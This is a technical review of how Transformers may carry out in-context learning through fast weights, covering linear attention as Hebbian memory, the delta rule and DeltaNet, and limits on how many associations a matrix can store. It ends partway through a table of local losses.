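# Fast Weights and Hebbian Plasticity as a Mechanism for In-Context Learning in Transformers

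## In-context learning, fast weights and learning rules

In-context learning is the ability of a neural network to get better at a task from examples in its input, without any change to its trained weights. Large language models are the familiar case. Suppose a model receives this prompt:

> The soup was cold. → B
> What a lovely view. → A
> The staff were rude. → B
> We would happily come back. →

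If the three examples in a prompt use the letter A to mark praise, a capable model labels a new piece of praise A. Training did not fix that meaning, because the same model with the same weights answers B when the letters in the examples are swapped. The network must therefore store the pairing of letter and meaning while it processes the prompt, and the pairing is gone when the next prompt arrives. One explanation is that the network writes a temporary set of connection weights, called "fast weights", as it processes the prompt. The rules that researchers have proposed for writing them resemble either Hebb's rule from neuroscience, which strengthens the connection between two units that are active together, or gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks.

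In-context learning predates its name and is not limited to language models. In *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, Irie and Gershman (2025) trace it to 2001, when Hochreiter and colleagues trained a recurrent network to fit new functions from examples in its input. They don't consider its appearance in language models mysterious, because next-token prediction has the form of metalearning, in which a network is trained on many tasks so that it becomes a learner itself. The model receives the correct answer to each prediction as its next input, and internet text contains many small tasks.

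### Inside a Transformer block

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models, passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has two main parts.

The first is attention. From the vector xₜ of the current token, the layer computes three further vectors by multiplying xₜ with three trained matrices. The key kₜ is an address to file the token under, the value vₜ is the content to file, and the query qₜ is an address to look up. The layer takes the dot product of the query with the key of every token so far, which gives a score for each match. A function called the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers α that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

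yₜ = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₜvₜ

In the prompt above, a query from the last arrow could match keys from the earlier examples of praise and retrieve the letter A. Real Transformers run several such lookups, called heads, in parallel.

The second part is a feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. It processes each token's vector separately, so information from earlier tokens reaches it only through what attention has mixed into that vector. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy Transformer that has no attention layers. It is in effect a bigram model, which predicts the next token from only the current one.

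Ordinary attention therefore already has a memory, which is a list of keys and values. Every token adds one of each, and each new token has to search the whole list. Linear attention drops the softmax, so its output can be computed exactly from a fixed-size fast-weight matrix instead of the list.

### Slow weights, fast weights and two loops

The slow weights in such a network are its trained matrices, which stay fixed while the model is in use. Fast weights are also connection weights, a matrix W that multiplies incoming activity to produce outgoing activity, but the network rewrites W as it reads and resets it for each new sequence. Researchers who train networks on many small tasks call each sequence an episode, which usually consists of labelled examples followed by queries.

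The distinction between weights and activities is less sharp here than the terms suggest. Irie and Gershman note that the simplest fast-weight network is also a recurrent network, meaning it carries a state from step to step, but its state is a matrix instead of a vector. W is called weights because of how the network uses it.

Two learning processes run at different speeds. The inner loop updates the network's fast weights within an episode. The outer loop is ordinary training, which adjusts the slow weights across many episodes so that the inner updates become useful. It relies on backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards from the final error to every trained weight, in this case passing through the inner updates too. If an inner update is a gradient step, the outer loop needs gradients of gradients. Once training ends, only the inner loop runs. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2023),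 in *Hebbian and Gradient-Based Plasticity Enables Robust Memory and Rapid Learning in RNNs*, compare the outer loop to evolution and the inner loop to what an animal learns from its own experience. The comparison helps explain why a very crude inner rule can work, because the outer loop has shaped everything the rule receives.

### Three learning rules

A linear layer with fast weights W receives an input k and returns Wk. Each of the three rules below changes W by an outer product, scaled by a step size η. The outer product of two vectors v and k, written vkᵀ, is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is vᵢkⱼ. All three rules use k as the second vector and differ in the first.

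| Rule | Change to W | Information needed at the connection from unit j to unit i | Local? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian update | η v kᵀ | The activities at its two ends | Yes |
| Delta rule | η (v − Wk) kᵀ | The input activity, and the gap between target and output at unit i | Yes, if the target reaches unit i |
| Gradient descent through several layers | −η g kᵀ, where g is the gradient of a loss with respect to Wk | The input activity, and a signal computed from the layers above | No |

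The Hebbian update has no error term, so it adds an association to the weight matrix W even if W already stores it. In an example from Irie and Gershman, W starts at zero and the update stores the value v under the key (0, 1, 0). The second column of W becomes v, and reading with the same key returns v. After the update stores the same pair again, reading returns 2v instead of v.

Researchers use "Hebbian" in two slightly different ways. In Duan and colleagues' networks, the vector on the output side is the layer's own activity, as in Hebb's account of neurons. In fast-weight versions of attention, it is a value vector that the slow weights produce separately, and the units in the fast layer may never have had that activity. Irie and Gershman therefore use the term "Hebbian-like".

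The delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960, computes the value Wk that W currently returns for the key k, then updates W using only the difference between the target value v and Wk. With a step size of 1 and a key of length 1, if the same pair is stored twice in a row, the second update doesn't change W. Each update is one gradient descent step on the squared error ½‖v − Wk‖², whose gradient with respect to W is −(v − Wk)kᵀ.

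The Hebbian update, like the delta rule, can be written as a gradient step on a loss. Irie and Gershman list this loss as −vᵀWk, and one gradient step on it gives vkᵀ. The loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the output grows in the direction of v. It is therefore more useful to distinguish the two rules by the error term, which the delta rule has and the Hebbian update lacks.

Gradient descent through several layers is needed when the target belongs to the end of a network and the layer in question sits lower down. Let the output of W pass through a nonlinear function f and then through a second matrix U, and let e be the gradient of the loss with respect to the final output. Then

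g = f′(Wk) ⊙ Uᵀe

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The change to a connection in W now depends on the weights in U, which belong to other connections. Neuroscientists object that a synapse has no evident way of knowing them, and call this the weight transport problem. A computer has no such difficulty, though it does have to run a backward pass at each inner update. In exchange, the layers can change in a coordinated way towards one goal.

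Two families of models use explicit gradients in the inner loop. In the first, a test-time training layer takes gradient steps on a loss computed from the input, most simply the error in predicting each value from its key. With this loss and a linear layer, the update is the delta rule. Tandon and colleagues instead backpropagate the next-token prediction error through several blocks. In the second family, which Duan and colleagues call gradient-based plasticity, the network computes a loss from its own outputs and backpropagates it. Their loss is a weighted sum of squared outputs. They show that the gradient in the last layer is the output activity times a constant, so their rule is Hebbian there and differs from Hebbian plasticity only in the layers below.

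Duan and colleagues wrap both of their rules in the same update:

w(t+1) = (1 − η(t)) w(t) + η(t) α ∘ Δw(t)

Here w is the fast part of the weights, which the network adds to a slow part; Δw is the Hebbian or gradient term; and α holds a trained learning rate for each connection (∘ again multiplies entry by entry). The network produces the signal η(t) at each step. This signal is called neuromodulation, after chemicals such as dopamine that regulate plasticity in brains. It is a single number that controls both writing and forgetting. When it is near zero, the memory stays almost unchanged, and a larger value writes new content while erasing some of the old.

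### From brain theory to recurrent networks

The idea of a second, faster kind of weight came from brain theory. In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, von der Malsburg (1981) proposed that synapses switch quickly between a conducting and a non-conducting state, controlled by fine correlations in the timing of signals. Theories at the time could not express relations between active cells, such as that two of them represent parts of the same object. Fast switching would express these relations and serve as short-term memory, while slower plasticity served as long-term memory.

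Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, gave every connection in a neural network two weights, which were added together to give the effective weight. One changed slowly and held long-term knowledge, while the other changed quickly and decayed towards zero by 1% after each update. They taught a network 100 random pairings of 10-bit patterns, then five new pairings, which damaged its memory of the old ones. When they retrained it on some of the original pairings, even as few as a tenth, the rest at first recovered almost as well as the retrained ones, because the fast weights temporarily cancelled the damage. The network had no control over what it stored. Both weights were updated using the same error signal, based on targets the experimenters supplied, and differed only in learning rate, momentum and decay.

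In *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, Schmidhuber (1991) trained one network to change the weights of another. A slow network read the input and put out weight changes for a fast network, and gradient descent on the fast network's errors trained the slow network. Schmidhuber tried two ways of connecting them. In the first, the slow network had one output for every fast weight, which scales poorly to large networks. In the second, it had one output for each unit at either end of the fast connections, and the change to each weight was the product of the outputs for the two units it connected. Schmidhuber called this form "Hebb-like". The weight change is again an outer product, but here a trained network produces both vectors, much as trained matrices produce the keys and values of a Transformer.

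The tests were tiny. In one, the system learned within 6,000 time steps to remember which of three slots a car was parked in, despite random distracting inputs at every step and a delay of unpredictable length. That run used direct control, with one output per fast weight. On another small memory task, the product form also worked, but it took up to 800 steps, compared with up to 300 for direct control. The 1992 journal version, *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories*, argued that the scheme is efficient because a single weight may be enough to hold a piece of temporary information that would otherwise occupy a whole unit.

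The same argument about storage reappears in Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*. A recurrent network with H hidden units has H activities in which to keep its recent history, but H² connections among those units. So they gave the network a fast matrix A, and at each step let it fade a little and added the outer product of the hidden state h with itself:

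A(t) = λA(t−1) + ηh(t)h(t)ᵀ

In most of their experiments, the decay rate λ was 0.95 and η was 0.5. Multiplying A by the current hidden state gives a sum over all earlier hidden states, each weighted by its dot product with the current one and by how recent it is. This is a form of attention to the past that doesn't require storing a list of past states.

Ba and colleagues tested it with strings such as "c9k8j3f1??c", where the right answer is 9, the digit that followed c. With 20 hidden units, the fast-weight network got 1.81% of test strings wrong, while a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the standard recurrent design of the time, got 60.81% wrong. With 50 units the error rates were 0% and 1.85%, and with 100 units both networks were perfect. Fast weights thus added capacity that an ordinary network could also gain from more hidden units. Ba and colleagues call this a toy task well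 suited to their method, but it is a simple form of in-context learning, since the pairing of letters and digits changes with every string.

### Dense and sparse feedback

Feedback in an episode is dense if there is a target (some indication of the right answer) at every step and sparse if there is one at only a few. Chaudhary (2025), in *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers*, uses this distinction to explain when each rule does better, with Hebbian updates suited to sparse feedback and gradient-based updates to dense feedback. However, "a target at a step" can mean three different things.

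Feedback can mean that the right answer appears in the network's input, where the network can store it. Irie and Gershman distinguish two arrangements. With synchronous feedback, each example arrives with its answer, and a query arrives without one. With delayed feedback, the answer to each step arrives one step later, as in ordinary text.

It can also mean that the outer loop's training loss applies at that step. A network whose loss covers only the queries may still receive labels throughout the examples, and after training there is no outer loss.

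It can also mean that the inner update uses an error. The delta rule does so at every step, but it measures the error against a value vector that the network produced, which need not be the task's answer. Duan and colleagues' two rules never use the true answer directly. The answer reaches the fast weights only if it is part of the input, and the network has to learn to recognise it there. In Tandon and colleagues' method, the inner loss compares each prediction with the actual next token, so feedback from the context is dense in all three senses.

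The senses do not coincide in the four tasks that Chaudhary took from Duan and colleagues. The counts below follow the original task definitions, and the last column gives Chaudhary's label.

| Task | Steps per episode | Steps with the answer in the input | Steps with training loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying 5 numbers after a delay of 20 steps | 30 | 5 | 5 | Dense |
| Recalling rewards paired with cues | 20 | 10 | 20 | Dense |
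| Classifying images from one example per class | 10 | 5 | 5 | Sparse |
| Fitting a function from 10 examples | 30 | 10 | 30 | Sparse |

The labels "dense" and "sparse" match neither count. Copying is called "dense" because each token provides a target, but under the original formula the loss covers only the five recall steps, a smaller share of steps than in any of the other three tasks. Function fitting is called "sparse", though its loss covers every step. The mismatch is larger in Chaudhary's version of the classification task, which has 15 query images for each of five classes, so the loss applies to 75 of 80 steps. The third sense cannot distinguish the tasks, because neither inner rule receives the true answer as an error in any of them.

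A link between feedback and the learning rule would mean different things depending on which kind of feedback is scarce. If few answers appear in the input, a rule that stores each one in a single step may be enough, because there is little to store. If the training loss is rare, the difficulty is in the outer loop, and a poor result may reflect badly trained slow weights more than a bad inner rule. If the inner update has no error signal, the delta rule cannot run until the network produces a target.

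### What to establish about a system

Many systems loosely fit the phrase "fast weights", and four questions help to sort them. The first is what the network writes into the weights, such as a key with its value, a layer's own activity, or a gradient. The second is which rule it uses to write, and whether that rule contains an error term. The third is whether the change lasts beyond the current token. The influence of context on a layer's output can often be redescribed as a change in that layer's weights, but if the change is computed afresh for every token, the weights have stored nothing. The fourth is whether learning suffers when the fast weights are removed.

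There are two ways to test the last point, and they can give different results. Turning off fast-weight updates in a trained network shows whether that network depends on them. Training a second network of equal size without fast weights shows whether the task required them, or whether attention or a larger hidden state would have learned to serve the same function.

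## Linear attention as a Hebbian memory

An attention layer without its softmax computes the same output as a fast-weight layer with a Hebbian update. The two differ only in the order of multiplication, so the equivalence follows from algebra. Evidence is needed to determine how much such a memory can hold and how much of the equivalence remains when the softmax is restored.

### Regrouping the attention formula

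Let Kₜ be the matrix whose columns are the keys k₁ to kₜ, and Vₜ the matrix of the corresponding values. Ordinary attention is then

yₜ = Vₜ softmax(Kₜᵀqₜ)

The product Kₜᵀqₜ is the list of scores, one for each token so far. Without the softmax, only multiplications remain, and they can be grouped in either of two ways:

yₜ = Vₜ(Kₜᵀqₜ) = (VₜKₜᵀ)qₜ

The first grouping scores every stored key against the query and then adds up the values in proportion to their scores. The second combines all keys and values into one matrix, Wₜ = VₜKₜᵀ, before the query comes in. Written out by columns, this matrix is v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₜkₜᵀ. Each new token therefore adds one outer product to it:

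Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

yₜ = Wₜqₜ

The first line is the Hebbian update with a step size of 1, starting from W = 0. The second is an ordinary linear layer with weights W and the query as input. The layer can discard the key and the value after each write.

For long inputs, W takes much less memory than a list of keys and values. If each key and value has 64 numbers, W has 4,096 entries regardless of input length. The list reaches that size after 32 tokens and holds 1.28 million numbers after 10,000. The work per token also stays constant with W, whereas it grows with the length of the list.

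The update comes from Schmidhuber's 1991 paper and its 1992 journal version, *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories*. Those early fast networks received the input directly instead of a separate query, and a squashing function kept their weights within bounds. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, arrived at the same kind of network while looking for a form of attention that needs less compute. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that linear attention and fast-weight networks are formally equivalent, apart from normalisation. Irie and Gershman find the same derivation, for a special case, in Ba and colleagues' 2016 paper, and trace the underlying duality to 1964 work on the perceptron.

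The normalisation comes from the version of Katharopoulos and colleagues, who replaced the softmax instead of deleting it. They passed keys and queries through a function φ with positive outputs and divided by the sum of the scores, so that the attention weights still add up to one:

yₜ = Wₜφ(qₜ) / (zₜ · φ(qₜ)), where Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜφ(kₜ)ᵀ and zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ)

The extra vector z is a running sum of the keys. Later models mostly omit it, and Irie and Gershman report that omitting it makes no practical difference. The usual training algorithm uses both groupings. It cuts a sequence into chunks, applies the attention form inside each chunk, where the hardware can process all tokens at once, and carries W from one chunk to the next.

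### Two keys that overlap

A small example shows what this memory does well and badly. Suppose the keys have two entries and the values are single numbers, so that W is a row of two weights. The layer stores the value 1 under the key (1, 0) and the value −1 under the key (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1. Adding the two outer products gives

W = 1 · (1, 0) − 1 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.8)

Reading with the first key returns 0.4 instead of 1. Reading with the second returns 0.4 · 0.6 − 0.8 · 0.8 = −0.4 instead of −1. The reason is that the keys overlap: their dot product is 0.6, so each read picks up 0.6 of the other value. In general, reading with a stored key kᵢ gives

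Wkᵢ = vᵢ(kᵢ · kᵢ) + the sum of vⱼ(kⱼ · kᵢ) over all other pairs j

The second term, called cross-talk or interference, is zero only if the other keys are orthogonal to kᵢ or their contributions cancel.

Both numbers are wrong, but their signs are right, which would be enough for choosing between two labels. If the second pair occurs twice in the input, however, W becomes (−0.2, −1.6), and the first key returns −0.2, which has the wrong sign. Frequent examples outweigh rare ones because the update adds each pair in full, regardless of what W already returns.

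The same overlap lets the memory generalise. A new query (0.8, 0.6) matches neither key exactly. Its dot products with them are 0.8 and 0.96, so the layer returns 0.8 − 0.96 = −0.16, which has the same sign as the nearer example's value. If the keys are inputs and the values are labels, this is a simple form of in-context learning, in which the output is a sum of the labels, each weighted by its input's similarity to the query. A memory with orthogonal keys would recall every example without error, but it would still return a blend for a query that resembled two of them. Whether overlap helps or harms therefore depends on whether similar inputs should have similar answers, and the slow weights determine which inputs receive similar keys.

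### How many pairs a matrix can hold

Schlag and colleagues derive a first limit from this interference. A space of d dimensions has room for at most d orthogonal keys, so a layer that stores more than d pairs will make retrieval errors. A linear Transformer can exceed this limit when the sequence is longer than d tokens.

That limit applies if the layer must return the exact value. Often it is enough that the output resembles the right value more than any other candidate, as when a language model picks a word from a fixed vocabulary, and then the capacity is much higher. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, studied this case for p pairs of random vectors with d entries each, drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Recall succeeds if, for every key, the right value has a larger dot product with the output than all p − 1 others. They measure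 how full the memory is by the load

α = p log p / d²

Here d² is the number of weights, and log is the natural logarithm. In the limit of large d, the sum of outer products recalls every pair up to a load of 1/8, and the best possible matrix recalls every pair up to 1/2. For d = 64, these loads correspond to about 110 and 350 pairs, both well above 64. These counts are rough because the thresholds are exact only in the limit, which real matrices approach very slowly. In Giorlandino and colleagues' simulations, trained matrices stored more pairs than the formula predicts.

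Giorlandino and colleagues obtained the Hebbian threshold by a heuristic calculation that agreed with their simulations. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved that the Hebbian sum recalls every pair below 1/8, and that 1/2 is the exact limit for any matrix. (They use the inverse ratio, so their constants are 8 and 2.)

Their explanation of the gap starts from the size of the cross-talk. If the vectors are scaled to a length of about 1, the right value scores about 1. Every other pair in memory adds a random term of size about 1/d, and p such terms add up to noise with a standard deviation of about √p/d. The wrong values score only noise, but the largest of their p − 1 scores is about √(2 log p) times the standard deviation. The right value therefore wins if √(2p log p)/d is less than 1, which means α is below 1/2.

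This calculation covers a typical key. The right value's score is also noisy, and among p keys a few will have unusually low scores. Recalling every pair requires about p² comparisons to come out correctly, and each fails with a probability of about exp(−d²/4p). The expected number of failures goes to zero only if α is below 1/8. Between the two thresholds, the Hebbian sum still retrieves the right value for most keys, and the share it gets wrong shrinks slowly as the memory grows. A factor of four therefore overstates the Hebbian rule's disadvantage for in-context learning, which can usually tolerate occasional errors.

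Barnfield and colleagues close the gap by adding corrections to the Hebbian memory. They store all pairs by the Hebbian sum in most of the dimensions, check which keys retrieve the wrong value or retrieve the right one only by a narrow margin, and write weighted corrections for those keys into a small reserved block. This check requires reading the memory back, which error-correcting updates do at every step but the pure Hebbian update never does. The best matrix in these results can also depend on all the pairs at once, which is not possible for a layer reading a prompt.

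Keys in a trained network are not random vectors, and for real keys the overlaps themselves decide the outcome. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, predict the quality of recall from measured overlaps. They pass N keys through R random nonlinear features, sum the outer products with the values, and read with a stored key. If the values are roughly random, the cosine similarity between the output and the right value is about

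1 / √(1 + (N − 1)/R + S)

where S is the sum of the squared overlaps between that key and all the others. The middle term is noise from having too few features, and a larger matrix reduces it. With no overlap at all, a cosine of 0.95 takes about nine features per stored item. No enlargement removes S. If 100 keys each overlap by 0.1 with every other, S is 0.99, and the cosine cannot rise above 0.71 however large the matrix. On embeddings of photographs and medical scans, the predicted curves closely matched the measured ones, with no constants fitted to the results.

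Under the formula, a linear-attention layer can confuse its examples because its matrix is too small or because their keys are too similar. A bigger matrix may fix the first problem, while the second may require slow weights that map the examples to more distinct keys. The second problem is probably common in text, since the sentences in one prompt tend to resemble each other.

### Thirty-two pairs in a fixed matrix

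These results show what a matrix could hold, but not whether a network learns to use it. In *Constant-Memory Recall*, Larson (2026) tested this with a small two-block network with a 64 × 64 fast-weight matrix in each block. Its update includes an error term, so the experiment is evidence about fixed-size matrix memories in general, not the purely Hebbian rule. Each episode arranged 32 tokens in a random cycle and presented each token with its successor. The network then received one token as a query and had to pick its successor from the 32.

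Over three training runs, the network answered 99.95% of queries correctly, where guessing would give 3.1%. Accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher when up to about 1,600 tokens of filler separated the pairs from the query. The filler contained no new pairs, so this shows that the memory persists, but not that it withstands interference. When Larson set the first block's matrix to zero just before the query, accuracy fell to between 0.02% and 3.4%, while erasing the second matrix changed almost nothing, so the trained network depends on what it wrote into the first matrix. The design of the keys probably made the task easier. Each key blended a learned vector with a fixed random vector for that token, with more weight on the random one, so the keys overlapped little from the start.

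With 48 pairs, accuracy was 1.9%, slightly below the 2.1% expected from guessing. Insufficient training looks like a more plausible cause than a full memory. That network had trained for only 5,000 steps, against 20,000 for the 32-pair version. Its load measure, with d = 64, was also about 0.05, well under even the Hebbian threshold of 1/8. The comparison with that threshold is loose, because the theory assumes random keys and very large matrices. Larson draws no conclusion about capacity from this result.

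Larson also trained a Transformer of nearly equal size on the 32-pair task. It stayed at chance (2.8%), even though it kept every key and value and so had all the information needed to answer. Eleven configurations, with up to 44.6 million parameters and 60,000 training steps, did no better. Earlier work that Larson cites found attention better at recall than the recurrent networks it tested, so something in the training setup probably caused the failure, though Larson did not identify what. Until a Transformer learns the task, this experiment can't show how much memory the matrix saves. The other baseline, a recurrent network with a vector state, also failed, but it had 64 times less memory and updated it differently.

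### What the softmax adds

Unlike a fast-weight matrix, ordinary attention has a memory that grows with the input, and its retrieval is sharp. The exponential in the softmax turns a modest difference in scores into a large difference in attention weights.

The two-key example illustrates the second point. If the query is the first key multiplied by 10, the scores are 10 and 6, and the softmax gives the two values weights of 0.98 and 0.02. The output is 0.96, close to the correct 1. In linear attention, the same scaling changes the output from 0.4 to 4 but leaves the relative weights of the two values unchanged. However, the slow weights have to learn to make the softmax sharp. With the unscaled query, the scores are 1 and 0.6, the weights are 0.60 and 0.40, and the softmax output is 0.2, which is further from the correct answer than linear attention's 0.4.

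Without the softmax, a layer that keeps the complete list produces the same outputs as one that keeps only W. Irie and Gershman point out that even an infinitely long list would therefore be no more powerful than the fixed matrix. The additional entries help only if retrieval is sharp.

In a formal sense, the equivalence can be extended to the softmax. The exponential of a product of two numbers is an infinite sum,

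exp(kq) = 1 + kq + (kq)²/2 + (kq)³/6 + …

and each term is a function of k times the same function of q. With vectors the expansion works in the same way. Softmax attention is therefore linear attention with an infinitely long φ, and its fast-weight matrix would have infinitely many columns. No one could store such a matrix, so the layer keeps the list instead. Researchers have tried to approximate φ with a finite number of random features, but Irie and Gershman report that this works poorly in practice.

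The accuracy a finite approximation can reach depends on the trained weights. In *Ghost in the Kernel*, Liu and Zhou (2026) observed that certain products of attention weight matrices in pretrained language models have rapidly decaying eigenvalues, so a few directions account for most of their effect. They proved that, under this condition, linear Transformers can efficiently approximate a close relative of softmax attention, which uses a Gaussian similarity function without normalisation. This result supports converting pretrained models to linear attention, but it doesn't show that those models already use a small Hebbian matrix.

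Part of the fast-weight description also applies to standard Transformers. They too write a key and a value for each token, without an error term, and keep them for the rest of the sequence. But they store these pairs as a list, and no matrix of fixed size can reproduce the list's effect on every possible query. The capacity limits above do not apply to the list, because storing another pair leaves the old entries intact. Interference arises only at retrieval, where the softmax can suppress it.

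Because of this difference, the original linear Transformer performs much worse than the standard one. Fast-weight models with better update rules are competitive on average across many language tasks, according to Irie and Gershman, but standard Transformers still do much better when a task requires precise retrieval. Some recent models combine fast-weight layers with standard attention layers.

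### Whether the update is Hebbian

Each entry of the update vkᵀ is a product of one number for each end of the connection, as Hebb's rule requires. But in the fast layer, the incoming activity is the query q and the outgoing activity is y = Wq, and neither appears in the update. The value v comes from the slow weights.

In the earlier example, W is (1, 0) after the first write, so presenting the second key produces an output of 0.6. A rule that used the layer's own output in place of v would add 0.6 · (0.6, 0.8) to W, and the same key would then return 1.2. The rule would strengthen the existing response and could never store −1, because nothing in the layer has that value. Starting from W = 0, it would store nothing, since every output would be zero. Linear attention avoids both problems because v comes from outside the layer.

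Hebb's description applies if we imagine that v is forced onto the output units during each write. Older associative memories worked this way. In the correlation matrix memory that Kohonen described in 1972, the experimenter chose the pairs of patterns to associate. In linear attention, the slow weights determine the pairs. Schlag and colleagues see the advance of the 1991 networks as learning which patterns to associate. Ba and colleagues' recurrent network is closer to Hebb's idea because it stores its own hidden state, which is the actual activity of the units involved.

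"Hebbian" is therefore a fair description of the update's form and locality, provided that vᵢ is available at unit i, but it is misleading about where the second factor comes from. The source matters because slow weights can compute any vector and supply it as a value. If that vector is a prediction error, the same additive write performs a step of gradient descent, which is how a linear-attention layer can solve regression problems.

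### Possible counterparts in the brain

Irie and Gershman suggest how neurons could supply a separate value signal. In their proposal, a receiving neuron's firing rate is the output y and its internal calcium level is the value v, so a synapse strengthens when its input is active while calcium in the receiving neuron is high.

They assign the two quantities to two types of receptor for the transmitter glutamate. AMPA receptors largely determine the firing rate, and their density at each synapse would be the fast weight W. NMDA receptors largely determine calcium inflow, and their density would be a slower set of weights that turns the input into v. This division fits the known time scales, because stimulation can change AMPA receptors within seconds, while changes to NMDA receptors are usually slower. The fast changes also depend on calcium, as the update requires.

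Irie and Gershman call this account speculative. The evidence they cite shows that the components exist and are fast enough, but it doesn't show that brains use them to store keys and values. The match also relies on simplifications. Keys and queries have to be identical, whereas a Transformer computes them with different matrices, so it can store a token under one key and use the same token to search for another. Calcium has to depend linearly on the input, which it doesn't in real neurons. The model also leaves out the randomness of real synapses and their limited time window for plasticity.

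They also point to a parallel in the hippocampus. Cells in CA3 project to cells in CA1, and EC3, a region of the entorhinal cortex, gates changes in the strength of these connections. In fast-weight terms, CA3 provides both the key and the query, EC3 provides the value, and the response of CA1 is the output. This form of learning, called behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity, does not depend on whether the CA1 cell fires. The value therefore comes from a separate source, as it does in linear attention, so the closer biological match is a form of plasticity that neuroscientists class as non-Hebbian.

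## The delta rule: fast weights that correct their own errors

The Hebbian update writes each pair regardless of what the matrix already returns for that key. In 2021, Schlag and colleagues introduced DeltaNet, a linear Transformer whose layers use the delta rule, which reads the matrix's current value for a key before each write.

### Read, subtract, write

For each token, a DeltaNet layer computes a key, a value and a query as before, plus a single number βₜ between 0 and 1. It reads what the fast weights hold at the key and writes only the difference between that and the new value:

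Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The output is Wₜqₜ, as in linear attention. The update is a gradient step on the squared error, with βₜ as the step size. In ordinary training the experimenter sets the step size, but here a trained vector of slow weights computes it from the token, so the outer loop can learn which tokens are worth storing.

If the key has length 1, reading with it after the write returns (1 − βₜ) times the old value plus βₜ times the new one. At βₜ = 1 the new value replaces the old, and at βₜ = 0 nothing changes. The same update can be rearranged as

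Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. The first term erases only along the direction of the key, and leaves alone whatever W stores in directions orthogonal to it. Many later versions let βₜ go up to 2. Near 2, the first term reverses the sign of the content along the key, so repeated tokens can flip a stored sign back and forth and thereby record whether their number is odd or even. Irie and Gershman consider the wider range crucial for extending what such a layer can compute.

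Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, wrote the rule in a third way, which shows how close it is to the Hebbian one. The fast weights are still a plain sum of outer products, u₁k₁ᵀ + … + uₜkₜᵀ, but with corrected values:

uₜ = βₜ(vₜ − the sum of uᵢ(kᵢ · kₜ) over all earlier pairs i)

The subtracted sum is the cross-talk that earlier pairs would add when the layer reads with the new key. DeltaNet is thus a Hebbian memory that removes this cross-talk from each value before storing it. The correction protects only the new pair, which can still add cross-talk when the layer reads with an older key.

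Each corrected value depends on all the earlier ones, so a computer cannot calculate them independently. The 2021 training algorithm processed text one token at a time, which made large models impractical. Yang and colleagues found a way to process whole chunks at once and used it to train DeltaNets with up to 3 billion parameters.

### The two-key example, continued

In the earlier example, a layer stores the value 1 under the key (1, 0) and the value −1 under the key (0.6, 0.8). With βₜ = 1, the first write gives W = (1, 0). Reading with the second key then returns 0.6, so the error is −1 − 0.6 = −1.6, and the second write gives

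W = (1, 0) − 1.6 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.04, −1.28)

The second key now returns exactly −1, but the first returns 0.04. The first key returns 0.65 after a second pass through both pairs and 0.88 after a third. Each pass multiplies the remaining error by 0.36, the square of the overlap between the keys, and W approaches (1, −2), the only weights that recall both values exactly.

| What the layer has stored | Hebbian: first key, second key | Delta rule: first key, second key |
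|---|---|---|
| Each pair once | 0.4, −0.4 | 0.04, −1 |
| The same, then the second pair again | −0.2, −1.4 | 0.04, −1 |
| Both pairs, three passes | 1.2, −1.2 | 0.88, −1 |
| Both pairs, very many passes | Grows without limit | 1, −1 |

After a single pass, the delta rule has a larger total squared error than the Hebbian update (0.92 against 0.72), because it recalls the latest pair perfectly but the earlier pair less accurately. With a smaller step of βₜ = 0.5 for the second write, the two keys return 0.52 and −0.2, so recall of the earlier pair improves and recall of the latest pair worsens. If the keys were orthogonal, the two rules would give identical results, since the first read at each key would return zero and leave nothing to subtract.

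Error correction helps when the input repeats a pair, as in the second row of the table, or changes the value assigned to a key. For example, if the input assigns 1 to a key and later assigns −1 to the same key, the Hebbian sum returns 0, while the delta rule returns −1.

Neither advantage applies when a prompt presents many unrelated pairs once each. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, measured how many random pairs one matrix can hold if the layer only has to pick the right value from those stored. The number grew roughly as d^1.89 under the Hebbian update and d^1.48 under the delta rule, where d is the width of the keys. A likely reason for the delta rule's slower growth is that each corrective write damages earlier pairs.

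### Forgetting gates and local losses

DeltaNet removes old content only when a new key overlaps with the old one. Content under keys that never return stays in the matrix and adds noise to later reads. Other linear models have the opposite habit: they shrink the entire matrix by a factor λ at every step, which clears out old content whether or not anything has replaced it. *Gated DeltaNet* combines the two. It first fades the matrix, then reads from the faded version and corrects it:

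Wₜ = λₜWₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − λₜWₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The slow weights compute both λₜ and βₜ from the token. A layer can therefore erase its memory when the topic changes and keep it nearly intact in between. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), which introduced the model, reports that it outperforms both DeltaNet and Mamba2, a widely used model with decay but no error term.

Irie and Gershman show that each of these rules is a gradient step on a loss for a single layer and a single token. The table lists some of these rules, with W as the matrix before the update and ‖W‖² as the sum of its squared entries.

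| Model | New fast weights | Local loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | W + vkᵀ | −vᵀWk |
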